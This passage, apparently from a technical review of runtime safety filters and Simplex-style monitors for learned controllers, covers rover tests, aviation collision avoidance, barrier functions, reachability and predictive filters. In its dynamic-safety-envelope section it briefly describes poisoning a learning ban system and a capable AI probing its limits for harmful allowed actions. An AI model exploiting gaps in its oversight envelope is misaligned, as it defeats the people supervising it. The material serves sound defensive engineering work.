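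They tested the rover in three ways. When the controller commanded the rover to drive straight at a wall at nearly its top speed of 3 metres per second, the zones slowed it in time. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond lidar cycle. In a simulated attack, an outside user doubled the network's speed commands to as much as 2 metres per second. The rover started to weave, which it had not done noticeably at lower speeds, but the fallback limited its speed near the walls, and it reached the end of the corridor without an emergency stop.

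These runs show that the mechanism works on real hardware, but the study describes individual runs and does not measure how often the system fails. The rover's side zones were smaller than the braking calculation would suggest, because the corridor was only about 2 metres wide and larger zones would have caused many needless stops. The smaller zones were acceptable because the network's normal top speed was 1 metre per second. The rover's safety at the sides therefore depended partly on the network staying within that speed, and Simplex is supposed to make such reliance on the network unnecessary.

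### Evidence from aviation

The longest operational record comes from fighter aircraft, where the unverified controller is a human pilot. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system acts at the last instant before a crash, rolling the wings level and pulling up at five times the force of gravity. It then returns control to the pilot, who can also override it.

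In one training flight, a student lost consciousness during a hard turn and the jet fell from more than 3 miles to under 4,400 feet. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an official Air Force account, reports that the student would have died in less than four seconds if the system had not pulled the aircraft up. In development tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real emergencies, they are strong evidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 560, but they are too few to show that it is as low as one in a million.

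Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The manufacturer's later count is 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, figures a Lockheed Martin executive also gave in December 2026 when announcing that Israel would install the system on its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). These counts leave out needless interventions and crashes the system failed to prevent, so they don't give a success rate. But an unconscious pilot in a diving aircraft would almost certainly have died without the system.

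The Air Force's first requirement for Auto GCAS was to do no harm, its second was not to interfere, and its third was to prevent collisions. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and an automatic climb during an attack run could be dangerous. The designers therefore made the system intervene as late as possible, which they could do because the equations of flight and the map of the terrain are accurate enough to predict the last safe moment.

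Learned controllers have a shorter record. The X-62A, a modified F-16, has flown with AI agents in command, including in mock dogfights against crewed aircraft. Edwards Air Force Base reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights in less than a year. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory credits the aircraft's "safety trip system" for this pace, because the team could revise an agent and fly it again within hours without safety problems. Such quick revision is the practical benefit of a safety proof that doesn't depend on the learned controller. But 21 flights are too few to show that the system is safe, since even a perfect record would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 13% per flight, at 95% confidence.

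*DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that a standard F-16 flew in July 2026 with a kit that lets the pilot change between human and AI control with a switch. A pilot is a far more capable fallback than an automatic climb, but needs time to notice a problem and respond, so the switching calculation should include that time.

### Dynamic safety envelopes

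*Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* (Manheim, 2018) proposes extending this kind of protection beyond vehicles. Manheim argues that having a human approve an AI system's decisions, as many people suggest, often defeats the purpose, because developers use machine learning partly for its speed. A separate system can enforce limits at machine speed while people supervise those limits.

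For cars, such limits can come from physics. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for self-driving cars, a car must stay far enough back to stop in time even if the car in front brakes as hard as physically possible. If both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second and the one in front can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it will stop in 25 metres. The car behind needs 53 metres to stop under the earlier assumptions, so it must keep a gap of 53 − 25 = 28 metres. If every car obeys the rules, they will provably never collide.

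Nobody can derive such a distance for a stock market or a social network. Stock exchanges instead use circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move by more than a fixed amount. A circuit breaker needs no model of the market, but without one it gives a much weaker guarantee, and some kinds of manipulation continue despite it.

A *dynamic safety envelope* lies between the two. Automated tools track the situation and set the limits, and people review those limits at a manageable pace. Manheim's example is a system that automatically bans accounts spreading propaganda and keeps learning from live data. An attacker could post messages designed to corrupt its training so that it bans accounts the attacker chooses. A separate algorithm could detect that the behaviour of the banned accounts had changed, then pause the system or exclude the new data until someone had reviewed it. The envelope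 could also restrict which accounts the system may suspend without human approval.

The damage then depends on the ban limit and how quickly reviewers find the attack. If the operator allows 100 automatic bans a day and reviewers need two days, at most 200 innocent people lose their accounts, however inaccurate the classifier has become. But an attacker who changes tactics slowly may never trigger the detector. An attacker can also trigger it deliberately to halt the bans, then spread propaganda while the reviewers work.

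Manheim calls the proposal "essentially a stop-gap measure" that could make systems marginally safer but not fully safe, and wrote that he knew of no existing system of this kind. The paper doesn't specify how to compute an envelope and has no experiments. *Safe AI* (2022) concluded that researchers knew very little about how to construct safety envelopes systematically. Manheim limits the proposal to narrow machine learning. A more capable system that understood its envelope could look for harmful actions that the limits allow.

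One attraction is that a regulator or an industry body, rather than the developer, could set the envelope, just as a traffic authority could set the minimum gap between cars. The regulator would still have to decide how much useful activity to give up for safety, and Manheim acknowledges that people will disagree about this.

### When the fallback is unsafe

Every version of Simplex assumes that a safe fallback exists. On ice, the car from the earlier example might brake at 1 metre per second squared and need 200 metres to stop. If the monitor still switches at 53 metres, the car could hit the obstacle at about 18 metres per second. The proof did not cover ice, so this could happen even though the monitor and the brakes worked as designed.

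The fallback also limits what the learned controller may do. A neural network might be able to recover a drone from a spin that no conventional controller can handle, but a Simplex monitor would prevent the network from entering a spin, and the system could not rely on the network to recover from one. The architecture is therefore most useful when the simple controller can keep the plant safe and the learned one does the job better, and it is of little use when only the learned controller can do the job.

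For many machines the fallback is to stop, and stopping can be harmful. A lorry following a car at 20 metres per second needs 80 metres to stop if its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. If the car stops in 40 metres, the lorry will hit it unless the gap between them was at least 40 metres. A monitor that checks only the road ahead can cause this collision by triggering the stop. A pump that stops delivering painkillers leaves the patient in pain, and a ventilator that stops can kill the patient. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, and climbing away from the ground can take it towards another aircraft. The Air Force has been working on a system that combines ground and air collision avoidance.

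Engineers can sometimes replace a full stop with a milder response. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) gives the example of a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car should slow down and move closer, which may let its vision system recognise the object. Safety filters in control engineering make the response milder still by changing the proposed action as little as possible. With a milder response, engineers still need to prove that the car can stop later if the object turns out to be dangerous.

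### When the monitor and the controller share a sensor

Isolating the software does not help if both domains receive the same wrong measurement. On the rover, the neural network and the monitor both used the lidar distances. If the lidar reported an obstacle as farther away than it was, the network might drive the rover towards it and the monitor would allow this. Nesti and colleagues recorded no such error and consider it unlikely without a malfunction or deliberate interference, but they recommend adding a separate check for sensor faults.

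Faults shared by the network and the monitor can account for most of the risk. Suppose the network proposes a dangerous action once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor independently misses 1 in 1,000 of these. An accident then occurs about once in a million hours. If a sensor fault that defeats both occurs once in 10,000 hours, accidents become about 100 times as frequent, and improving the network or the monitor's software will barely reduce the accident rate.

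Auto GCAS largely avoids this problem because it uses satellite positioning and a terrain map, which are unaffected if the pilot is disoriented or unconscious. A self-driving car's monitor has a harder task, because it often has to recognise objects or judge the weather from camera images. The National Academies describe a car that may drive itself only on motorways, in daylight and in good weather, and that uses computer vision to check for fog. If the vision system makes a mistake, the check will be wrong too. Engineers can measure the check's error rate before deployment, but they have to assume that their test data resemble the conditions the car will meet. A radar or a roadside weather station would give the monitor evidence that does not depend on the camera, if it measures what the safety limit requires.

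## Safety filters that correct actions using an explicit model

A *safety filter* passes a proposed action unchanged if it is safe and otherwise replaces it, usually with the nearest safe action. If a network commands 3 metres per second where the limit is 1, the machine moves at 1 and the network keeps controlling it. A Simplex monitor would have to hand control to the fallback, because it cannot modify the learned controller's action.

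To find the limit, the filter has to predict where an action will lead, and the filters in this section do so with an explicit model. They have to predict further ahead than the next moment, because a collision can become unavoidable before it happens. For example, the car that needed 40 metres to brake from 20 metres per second cannot avoid an obstacle 30 metres ahead at that speed.

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) defines safety through sets of states. A set is *control invariant* if every state in it offers at least one permitted action that keeps the plant in the set. If the set contains no failure states, a filter can keep the plant safe forever by allowing only those actions. The safe set is the largest control invariant set that contains no failure states.

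Filters differ mainly in how they represent the safe set. A barrier function describes it with a formula, reachability analysis computes in advance which states belong to it, and a predictive filter checks that the plant is still inside it by planning a backup trajectory.

### Barrier functions

A *control barrier function* h gives each state a number that is non-negative inside the chosen set and negative outside it. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

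ḣ ≥ −α·h,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. When h is large, it may fall quickly. The permitted rate shrinks as h does, and when h is zero it may not fall at all.

Take a robot that moves along a line towards a wall at x = 10 metres. The controller sets its speed directly, so ẋ = u. The natural barrier function is the gap to the wall, h = 10 − x, which shrinks at speed u. With α = 0.5, the condition becomes

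u ≤ 0.5·(10 − x).

At x = 8, the limit is 1 metre per second. If the learned controller proposes advancing at 3, the filter reduces the speed to 1. The filter doesn't change a proposal to advance at 0.7 or reverse at 2.

For a machine with several inputs, the filter solves an optimisation problem at every step:

minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α·h(x).

In many machines, the inputs u enter the equations of motion linearly. The condition is then linear in u, and the problem becomes a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly.

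To see why the filter works, suppose the controller always closes the gap as fast as the filter allows. The gap then follows h = 2·e^(−0.5t). It is 0.74 metres after 2 seconds and 1.3 centimetres after 10, but it never reaches zero. Any other behaviour the filter allows keeps the gap at least this large. As with Simplex, the argument does not depend on how the controller chooses its proposals.

A larger α makes the filter intervene later. At x = 8, the speed limit is 0.2 metres per second if α is 0.1 and 10 metres per second if α is 5. The larger value is dangerous if the filter updates too rarely. With an update every 0.3 seconds, a robot at 10 metres per second covers 3 metres before the next check, and the wall is only 2 metres away. Schoellig and colleagues give a discrete-time version that prevents this by never letting h fall by more than its current value in one step. For this robot,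 that means α times the update interval must not exceed 1.

The gap alone is not a valid barrier function for a car, because the driver controls acceleration and the gap's rate of change depends only on speed. The function has to include the stopping distance. If d is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and a the strongest braking, a suitable choice is

h = d − v²/(2a).

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, with a = 5 and α = 0.5. At 80 metres from the obstacle, it may hold its speed but not accelerate. If it is still travelling at that speed at 60 metres, it must brake at 2.5 metres per second squared or harder, and if it has still not slowed by 40 metres, it must brake fully. A Simplex monitor with no delay or sensor error would do nothing until 40 metres and then brake fully.

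The car's function works because full braking always satisfies the condition. For more complicated machines, engineers may struggle to find a function whose condition the motors can always satisfy. *Safety on the Fly* (Knoedler, So and colleagues, 2025) avoids designing one by hand by simulating a fixed controller from the current state and using the smallest safety margin reached. This gives a valid barrier function for any fixed controller, provided the simulation runs long enough to include the worst moment. On a simulated Segway, a 5-second simulation accepted some states from which the filter later failed, while 10 seconds gave almost the same result as 30. A poorly chosen controller makes the filter more cautious than necessary.

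*Control Barrier Functions* (2019), a tutorial on the method, cites applications to groups of robots and to collision avoidance between fixed-wing aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes the use of barrier functions on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that AI agents have also flown.

### Margins for a model that is slightly wrong

Suppose the model omits a slope that pushes the robot towards the wall at 0.4 metres per second, so the true dynamics are ẋ = u + 0.4. A controller that always commands the highest speed the filter allows then moves the robot at 0.5·(10 − x) + 0.4. This speed reaches zero at x = 10.8, so the robot ends up 0.8 metres past the wall. Starting from x = 8, it crosses the wall after about 2.5 seconds, even though the filter enforces its condition correctly throughout.

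If the engineer knows that the drift is at most 0.4, the filter can subtract it from the permitted speed:

u ≤ 0.5·(10 − x) − 0.4.

The limit at x = 8 falls from 1 to 0.6, and the robot approaches the wall without crossing it. The table shows where the robot comes to rest if its controller always pushes to the limit.

| Actual drift (m/s) | Without the margin | With a margin of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
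| −0.4 | 9.2 m | 8.4 m |
| 0 | 10 m | 9.2 m |
| 0.4 | 10 m + 0.8 m | 10 m |
| 0.6 | 10 m + 1.2 m | 10 m + 0.4 m |

The margin leaves 0.8 metres of usable space unused on a day without drift. If the actual drift exceeds the bound, the robot crosses the wall, but only by the excess divided by α. A larger α also reduces this overshoot, within the limit that the update interval sets.

For a general plant, the engineer works out the most that the model error could reduce ḣ and requires the model's prediction to exceed −α·h by at least that amount. The machine must also be strong enough to cancel the error. With a drift of 0.4, the robot has to drive backwards at 0.4 to stand still at the wall. If it has no reverse gear, the slope will push it through the wall regardless of what the filter commands.

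A safety filter needs a separate margin for position errors, as the switching distance for the braking car did. *Physical AI* therefore lists recent state estimates with justified error bounds among the requirements for a safety filter.

Knoedler and colleagues tested the effect of a margin on a small quadcopter. Their model assumed that the craft would accelerate exactly as commanded, and they treated the difference from its real behaviour as a bounded disturbance. The filter simulated 64 possible disturbance sequences over the next 5 seconds and used the worst to set the margin. On six random flight paths near an obstacle, with α = 5, the quadcopter collided every time without the margin and never with it. The filter without the margin also prevented collisions when α was small enough, but an engineer would have to find that value by trial and error. The tests support the method but don't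 prove that it is safe, since 64 samples may not include the worst disturbance.

Allowing for disturbances helped less in simulations of a one-fifth-scale racing vehicle. The crash rate was 0.80 without a filter, 0.12 with a filter that ignored disturbances and 0.09 with one that allowed for them, so most of the improvement came from having any filter.

### Computing the largest safe set

A barrier function may rule out many states that are actually safe. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis*, named after a type of equation in mechanics, finds the whole safe set. Let ℓ(x) be the margin to failure in state x, for example the distance to an obstacle, with negative values for failure. The *safety value* V(x) is the best worst-case margin that the plant can achieve from x onwards:

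V(x) is the smallest value of ℓ along the future path from x when the controller acts to maximize that value and the disturbance acts to minimize it.

For the car, the best response is full braking, so V = d − v²/(2a), which is the earlier barrier function. At 20 metres per second and 53 metres from the obstacle, V is 13 metres. If the brakes might deliver only 4 metres per second squared instead of 5, V is 3 metres in the worst case. At the same speed but 30 metres from the obstacle, V is −10 metres even if the brakes deliver the full 5, so a crash is certain.

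If V is positive, some response keeps the plant from failing under every disturbance within the assumed bounds. V does not fall while the plant follows the best response, so a filter can let the learned controller do anything while V is positive and apply the best response when V reaches zero. If V is negative, some disturbance within the bounds causes a failure whatever the controller does, so no filter can guarantee safety from that state. V therefore identifies the entire safe set, and any set that another method certifies under the same assumptions must lie inside it.

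A computer can find V by working backwards from failure. It starts with V = ℓ everywhere, then repeatedly replaces the value of each state with the smaller of the margin at that state and the best worst-case value that the plant can reach in one step. Consider a toy car that moves a whole number of metres per step and can change its speed by 1 metre per step. It is 5 metres from a wall and moving at 3 metres per step. The value of this state starts at 5 and falls to 2 after one pass, 0 after two and −1 after three, where it stays. The car will hit the wall because even with the hardest braking it travels 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 metres before stopping.

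The computer has to do this for every combination of values of the state variables. With 100 grid points per variable and 4 bytes per value, n variables need 4 × 100^n bytes of memory, so each added variable multiplies the memory by 100.

| State variables | Grid points | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 million | 4 megabytes |
| 4 | 100 million | 400 megabytes |
| 5 | 10 billion | 40 gigabytes |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 4 terabytes |
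| 12 | 10²⁴ | 4 trillion terabytes |

A drone has at least 12 state variables, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) puts the practical limit for grids at about five. A coarser grid saves memory but makes the boundary less accurate. In *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023), Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues used 5.1 million points for a wheeled robot with three state variables, spaced 2 centimetres and 2 degrees apart. For a blimp with four variables, they used 5.6 million points, which left only 21 headings. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) reviews theoretical work on reducing the growth in grid points as variables are added, and some filters learned from data replace the grid with a neural network.

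### Using the safety value in a filter

A filter that never let V fall would be too cautious, because the machine could never approach an obstacle. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes the usual remedy of intervening only near the boundary of the safe set. The resulting corrections are abrupt, because the best response is often to steer or brake as hard as possible.

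Borquez and colleagues smoothed the corrections by using V as a barrier function, requiring V̇ ≥ −γ·V under the worst disturbance, where γ has the same role as α. They proved that if V has no kinks, some available action always meets this condition for any non-negative γ. The engineer can therefore adjust γ for performance without losing the guarantee. In their blimp simulation, a γ of 0.75 produced a long, winding route, while a γ of 4 let the blimp fly fairly close to the obstacles. A conventional barrier function gave a path similar to the one with a γ of 4 but performed somewhat worse because it excluded more states.

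Kinks in V appear where two escapes are equally good. For example, a robot heading straight for a round obstacle can pass it equally well on the left or the right, so V has no single slope there for the filter to use. In the one case that Borquez and colleagues examined, using the slope from either side worked.

The proof for the switching filter also assumes that the filter can act the instant V reaches zero. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) tested a filter that acts at intervals instead. A simulated robot drove among four obstacles at 0.3 metres per second, under a controller designed to ignore them. The filter had an exact model and perfect measurements. The table shows the number of runs out of 100 without a collision.

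| Time between updates | Original boundary | Expanded boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 11 | 67 |
| 0.2 s | 5 | 82 |
| 0.3 s | 6 | 85 |
| 0.4 s | 6 | 86 |

With updates every 0.4 seconds and a drift of up to 0.03 metres per second, the robot could travel 13 centimetres between checks and enter the unsafe region before the filter reacted. The expanded boundary includes every state from which the robot could reach the original boundary within one update interval under the worst-case control action and disturbance.

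Collisions still occurred in most runs, even though the filter had a perfect model, because V assumes that the best response can change continuously, whereas the robot had to hold each command until the next update. Borquez suggests that longer intervals gave better results because they produced a wider margin, and the controller rarely behaved as badly as the margin allowed for. The collisions were shallow, with a median depth of 12 millimetres at the longest interval, compared with 46 for the original boundary.

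### Planning a way back to safety

A *predictive safety filter* does not need a description of the whole safe set. At each step it looks for a plan that starts with the proposed action and ends somewhere safe. It solves

minimise ‖u₀ − u_proposed‖ over the planned actions u₀, …, u_(N−1),

subject to three requirements. Each planned state must follow from the previous one according to the model, every state and action must stay within its limits, and the last state must lie in a *terminal safe set*. This is a small set in which the engineer already knows how to keep the plant. For the car, it can consist of standing still with the brakes on. As in model predictive control, the filter carries out only the first action and then plans again.

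Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, 30 metres from an obstacle, and each proposal lasts for one second. The learned controller proposes to accelerate at 3 metres per second squared. The car would cover 11.5 metres in that second and reach a speed of 13 metres per second, after which it would need 16.9 metres to stop. The total is 28.4 metres, so a safe plan exists and the proposal passes. A proposal to accelerate at 4 would require 31.6 metres, so the filter would reduce the acceleration to 3.5, which requires just under 30 metres.

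After the car takes the first step of a plan, the rest of the plan is still valid, and the filter can extend it with one more step of standing still. This guarantees that at least one plan exists at the next update and, by the same reasoning, at every update after that. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) describes this argument, which engineers call *recursive feasibility*. The argument requires an accurate model and a terminal set that the controlled system can remain in.

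A longer plan makes the filter less cautious but takes longer to compute. If the car has to be stationary at the end of a 3-second plan, it can never exceed 15 metres per second, even on an empty road, because it can slow by only 5 metres per second each second. A 6-second plan raises the limit to 30. In a two-variable example from Wabersich and Zeilinger, the terminal set covered roughly a seventh of the permitted region, but with 20 planned steps the filter could certify almost the whole region.

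The margin for model errors also has to grow along the plan, as it does in model predictive control. If an unknown drift of up to 0.4 metres per second acts on the robot near the wall, its position may be off by 0.4 metres after one second and by 2 metres after five. A plan that makes no corrections on the way must therefore use 9.6 metres as the wall's position at one second and 8 metres at five.

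### Recovering when no safe plan exists

A gust stronger than the engineer assumed can push the plant into a state from which no plan meets all the requirements. The optimisation then has no solution, so the filter has no action to apply.

Wabersich and Zeilinger let the plan break the plant's limits, but by as little as possible. Their filter first calculates the smallest total violation that any plan can achieve. It then looks for the action closest to the proposal among plans whose total violation is no larger than this minimum. When the plant is well inside its limits, the minimum is zero and the filter works as before.

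This is enough to produce an action, but not to guarantee that the plant returns within its limits. Suppose the best plan has a car 0.1 metres over a lane limit ten steps from now. One step later, the violation is nine steps away but can still be 0.1 metres. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore make the limits slightly stricter for each step further into the plan. If they tighten by 0.004 metres per step, the violation counts as 0.14 metres at ten steps away and 0.136 at nine, so the total violation has to fall as time passes. A barrier function on the final planned state does the same for plans that cannot reach the terminal set in time.

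The total violation provably shrinks to zero if it starts below a computed threshold and no further disturbances occur. The total is itself a barrier function, so it also measures how far the plant is from recovering. In a simulation of a car travelling at about 5 metres per second, with a limit of 2 metres on either side of the centre line, every run shown that started at an extreme point of the recoverable region returned within the limits. The stricter limits slightly reduce the set of states the filter treats as safe.

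This kind of recovery suits limits that a machine can cross without immediate harm. A car can return to its lane after straying 0.1 metres over the marking, but not after driving into a wall. The engineer therefore has to set the limit far enough from the wall for the car to recover before hitting it.

### Controllers that propose several actions

Safety filters usually start from a single proposal. If an obstacle makes that proposal impossible, the nearest safe action may be to stop in front of the obstacle and stay there, even though the learned controller had other good options. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (Jun and Joa, 2026) addresses this problem for controllers that propose several distinct paths, each with a weight.

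One example is a car in a simulated car park with four parking places. Four trained networks each propose a path to one place, and paths to places that are close and straight ahead get higher weights. The filter treats the weighted paths as a probability distribution, with some spread around each path, and searches for the most probable path that stays within all the limits. If a wall blocks the path with the highest weight, the search can settle near another path without a separate rule for switching.

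Jun and Joa compared this filter with one that followed only the highest-weighted path and one that corrected all four paths separately and then picked the best result over the planning period. In half of the 100 scenarios, a wall blocked the side that the controller initially preferred. The table shows how often the car reached a parking place in 50 attempts per case.

| Filter | 1-second plan, blocked | 1-second plan, open | 2-second plan, blocked | 2-second plan, open |
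|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-weighted path only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Each path separately | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| All paths together | 48 | 50 | 50 | 49 |

The new filter succeeded in 98 of 100 scenarios with the shorter plan and 99 with the longer one. None of the three filters allowed a collision, but the older two mostly kept the car safe by leaving it stationary.

With four paths and a 2-second plan, the new filter took about 80 milliseconds per step on a fast desktop computer. Correcting the paths separately took 237 milliseconds in the blocked layout and 351 in the open one. Only the new filter's average time was within the simulation's 100-millisecond step.

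The collision result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The filter has no terminal safe set, and Jun and Joa acknowledge that it does not guarantee recursive feasibility. The obstacles never moved, and the simulated car could stop from its top speed of 3 metres per second in a single step, so stopping was nearly always possible. A real car braking at 5 metres per second squared would need 0.9 metres to stop from that speed. Even for this simulation, 100 runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence.

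### Choosing between the three methods

The methods divide the work differently between the design stage and the moment of action.

| | Barrier function | Reachability | Predictive filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed besides a model | A valid function h | A margin to failure ℓ | Limits and a terminal safe set |
| Work in advance | Finding h | Computing V for every state | Finding a small terminal set |
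| States accepted | Often only part of the safe set | The whole safe set, apart from grid error | States that can reach the terminal set in time |
| Work at each step | One small optimisation | A look-up or one small optimisation | Optimising a whole plan |
| Allowance for model error | A lower permitted rate | A worst-case disturbance in V | Stricter limits along the plan |

Reachability suits a machine with three or four state variables, because a computer can do the demanding calculation once and the filter then lets the machine use the whole safe set. A barrier function suits a fast machine with a small processor, if the designer can find one. Predictive filters can handle more state variables without an explicit safe set, but they need a powerful enough computer on board. Their optimisation is a quadratic program for linear models with linear constraints. For nonlinear models it is generally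 *nonconvex*, so a solver may stop at a plan that is not the best one, or fail to find a valid plan even when one exists.

Engineers can also combine the methods, because both the safety value and the total violation in Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter can serve as barrier functions. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) replaces the total violation with an explicit approximation, so the filter no longer has to optimise a whole plan at each step while the machine is moving. The guarantee then depends on the accuracy of the approximation.

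Whichever method they use, engineers need a fallback for when the optimisation fails or takes too long, which *Physical AI* also lists as a requirement. A predictive filter with a terminal safe set can carry out the next step of its last valid plan. That plan remains safe as long as the plant behaves as the model predicted.

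## Building safety filters without an explicit model

A robot arm that picks up an open bag of sweets has to avoid spilling them, but nobody can write usable equations for how the bag folds and the sweets slide. A conventional safety filter needs a state, a model of the dynamics, a definition of failure, and a certificate, such as a barrier function, that shows the system can stay safe. Engineers can learn any of these components from data, but each one they learn removes part of the safety proof.

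| Ingredient | With an explicit model | Learned replacement | What the engineer can no longer prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Named, measured quantities | Latent state | That it contains everything relevant to safety |
| Dynamics | Equations with a bounded error | Fitted model or neural network | That the error stays bounded away from the data |
| Failure | A formula, such as distance below zero | Classifier trained on labelled examples | That it recognises every failure |
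| Certificate | A function or plan checked against the model | Neural network | That its conditions hold in every state |

An engineer who has good equations for part of the plant can keep them and learn only the rest.

### Learned dynamics with error bounds

The mildest change is to keep the measured state and learn how it evolves. For a linear plant, an engineer can fit the matrices A and B to recorded data and calculate bounds on their errors, Δ_A and Δ_B. As Schoellig and colleagues explain in their October 2026 review, the real plant then behaves like the fitted model with a larger disturbance,

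Δ_A·x + Δ_B·u + w,

so the usual margins for model error still work. If the car's fitted gain is wrong by at most 0.05 and the throttle never exceeds 40, the gain error adds at most 2 metres per second to the disturbance. More data shrink this bound, although some linear plants need an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

A neural network has no such formula. The engineer can measure its error at tested states, but to bound the error between them, also needs a limit on how fast it can change. Take a network that predicts a robot's drift along a 10-metre corridor, tested at points 0.1 metres apart. Every position is within 0.05 metres of a test point. If the error is at most 0.05 metres per second at those points and cannot change by more than 2 metres per second per metre, it is at most 0.05 + 2·0.05 = 0.15 metres per second everywhere. This takes about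 100 tests. With six state variables tested equally finely, it would take 100⁶, or a trillion. The limit of 2 depends on the real plant as well as the network. Spectral normalisation, which kept the learned correction in Neural Lander from changing abruptly, limits only the network.

*Gaussian processes* are models that attach an uncertainty to each prediction, and the uncertainty usually grows away from the data. This uncertainty still depends on the engineer's assumptions. Schoellig and colleagues illustrate this with a car crossing terrain whose height follows a cosine curve, where one stretch has no measurements. A Gaussian process with well-chosen settings gave wide uncertainty bands there, while a simpler model built from the right periodic functions predicted the terrain accurately. With unsuitable settings or functions, both methods could be confident and wrong in that stretch, with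 no measurements to reveal the mistake.

### Learned certificates

Even with perfect equations, computing the safety value on a grid becomes impractical beyond about five state variables. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (Kim, Sharpless and colleagues, 2025) therefore keeps the equations and trains a neural network to approximate the safety value. Each training step measures how far the network's output at random states violates the equation that the true safety value satisfies, then adjusts the weights to reduce the violation. The network uses sine functions, so its output has no kinks. It also takes the rate γ as an input, so an engineer can make the filter more or less cautious without retraining the network.

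The test of the method used three simulated cars that had to avoid each other. Each car has two position variables and a heading, so the state has nine variables. Training took about seven hours on one graphics processor. The table compares the result with an earlier kind of neural barrier function at γ = 0.5.

| Certificate | Judged safe, but the cars collided | Judged unsafe, but no collision |
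|---|---|---|
| Earlier neural barrier function | 28.2% | 1.6% |
| Reachability barrier network | 1.4% | 0% |
| The same network with a correction | 0% | 12.0% |

The remaining 1.4% arises because training a certificate makes the average violation small but does not limit the violation in any particular state. To correct this, the researchers simulated 3 million starting states, compared the network's values with the margins that the cars actually achieved, and subtracted an allowance for the error. The allowance removed the collisions but made the filter reject more safe states. It was easy to calculate only because the equations were available to simulate.

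### Filters learned from inputs and outputs

Some plants have plenty of recorded data but no equations. For many machines the barrier condition is linear in the action, so in each state the filter uses the model and the barrier function only to draw a boundary between permitted and forbidden actions. For the robot 2 metres from the wall, the boundary was a speed of 1 metre per second. *Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes* (2024) describes training a network to predict this boundary directly. In simulations, the resulting filter was close to one designed with the true dynamics. But if it permits an unsafe action, the engineer has no separate model to compare with measurements and no barrier function to inspect.

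*Pre-Trained Vision Models as Perception Backbones for Safety Filters in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes another option, in which engineers learn a dynamics model and a barrier function from recorded runs and treat any state unlike those in the runs as unsafe. According to the paper, the learned dynamics may be inaccurate, and the learned barrier function may not satisfy the barrier condition.

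Linear plants are an exception, because recorded data can replace the equations without loss. According to Willems' lemma, every possible short trajectory of a linear plant is a combination of recorded ones, if the recordings are varied enough. The car with the trailer settled at 15 metres per second with a throttle of 25 and at 19 with a throttle of 30. Twice the second reading minus the first gives a throttle of 2·30 − 25 = 35 and a predicted speed of 2·19 − 15 = 23, which matches the true equation, 0.8·35 − 5. This prediction requires no estimate of the gain or the hill. Schoellig and colleagues list stability and constraint satisfaction among the guarantees that controllers based on this idea can retain, with allowances for noise. The lemma does not help with a plant that is far from linear, such as a bag of sweets.

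### Filters that use camera images

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) replaced all four ingredients. Their filter uses a *world model*, a network that compresses camera images into a latent state and predicts how that state will change after a given action. They trained it on 1,300 recordings of a robot arm with an open bag of Skittles. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of these, lifted the bag without spilling in 150, and spilled in the other 150. They then labelled the images that showed a spill and trained a classifier ℓ, which is negative for latent states that correspond to a spill.

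The classifier detects a spill only after it has happened. To detect one in advance, the researchers applied the backward calculation from reachability analysis to the latent state z:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(z′)},

where z′ is the latent state that the world model predicts for the next step and the maximum is over the available actions. In a simulated task with blocks, the classifier reacted at step 28, when the blocks had fallen over, while V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

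Each latent state in the Skittles task consisted of 98,304 numbers, so a grid was impossible. The researchers approximated V with *reinforcement learning*, a form of trial-and-error training, and ran the trials in the world model rather than on the robot. The same training produced a fallback controller. On the real robot, the filter checked the proposed action's predicted result 15 times a second and switched to the fallback if V was 0.3 or lower.

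To test the filter, the researchers trained a deliberately poor controller that lifted the bag by its closed end. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. If the filter had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Three of the four remaining spills involved a single sweet. The filter did not hamper a good controller, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without it.

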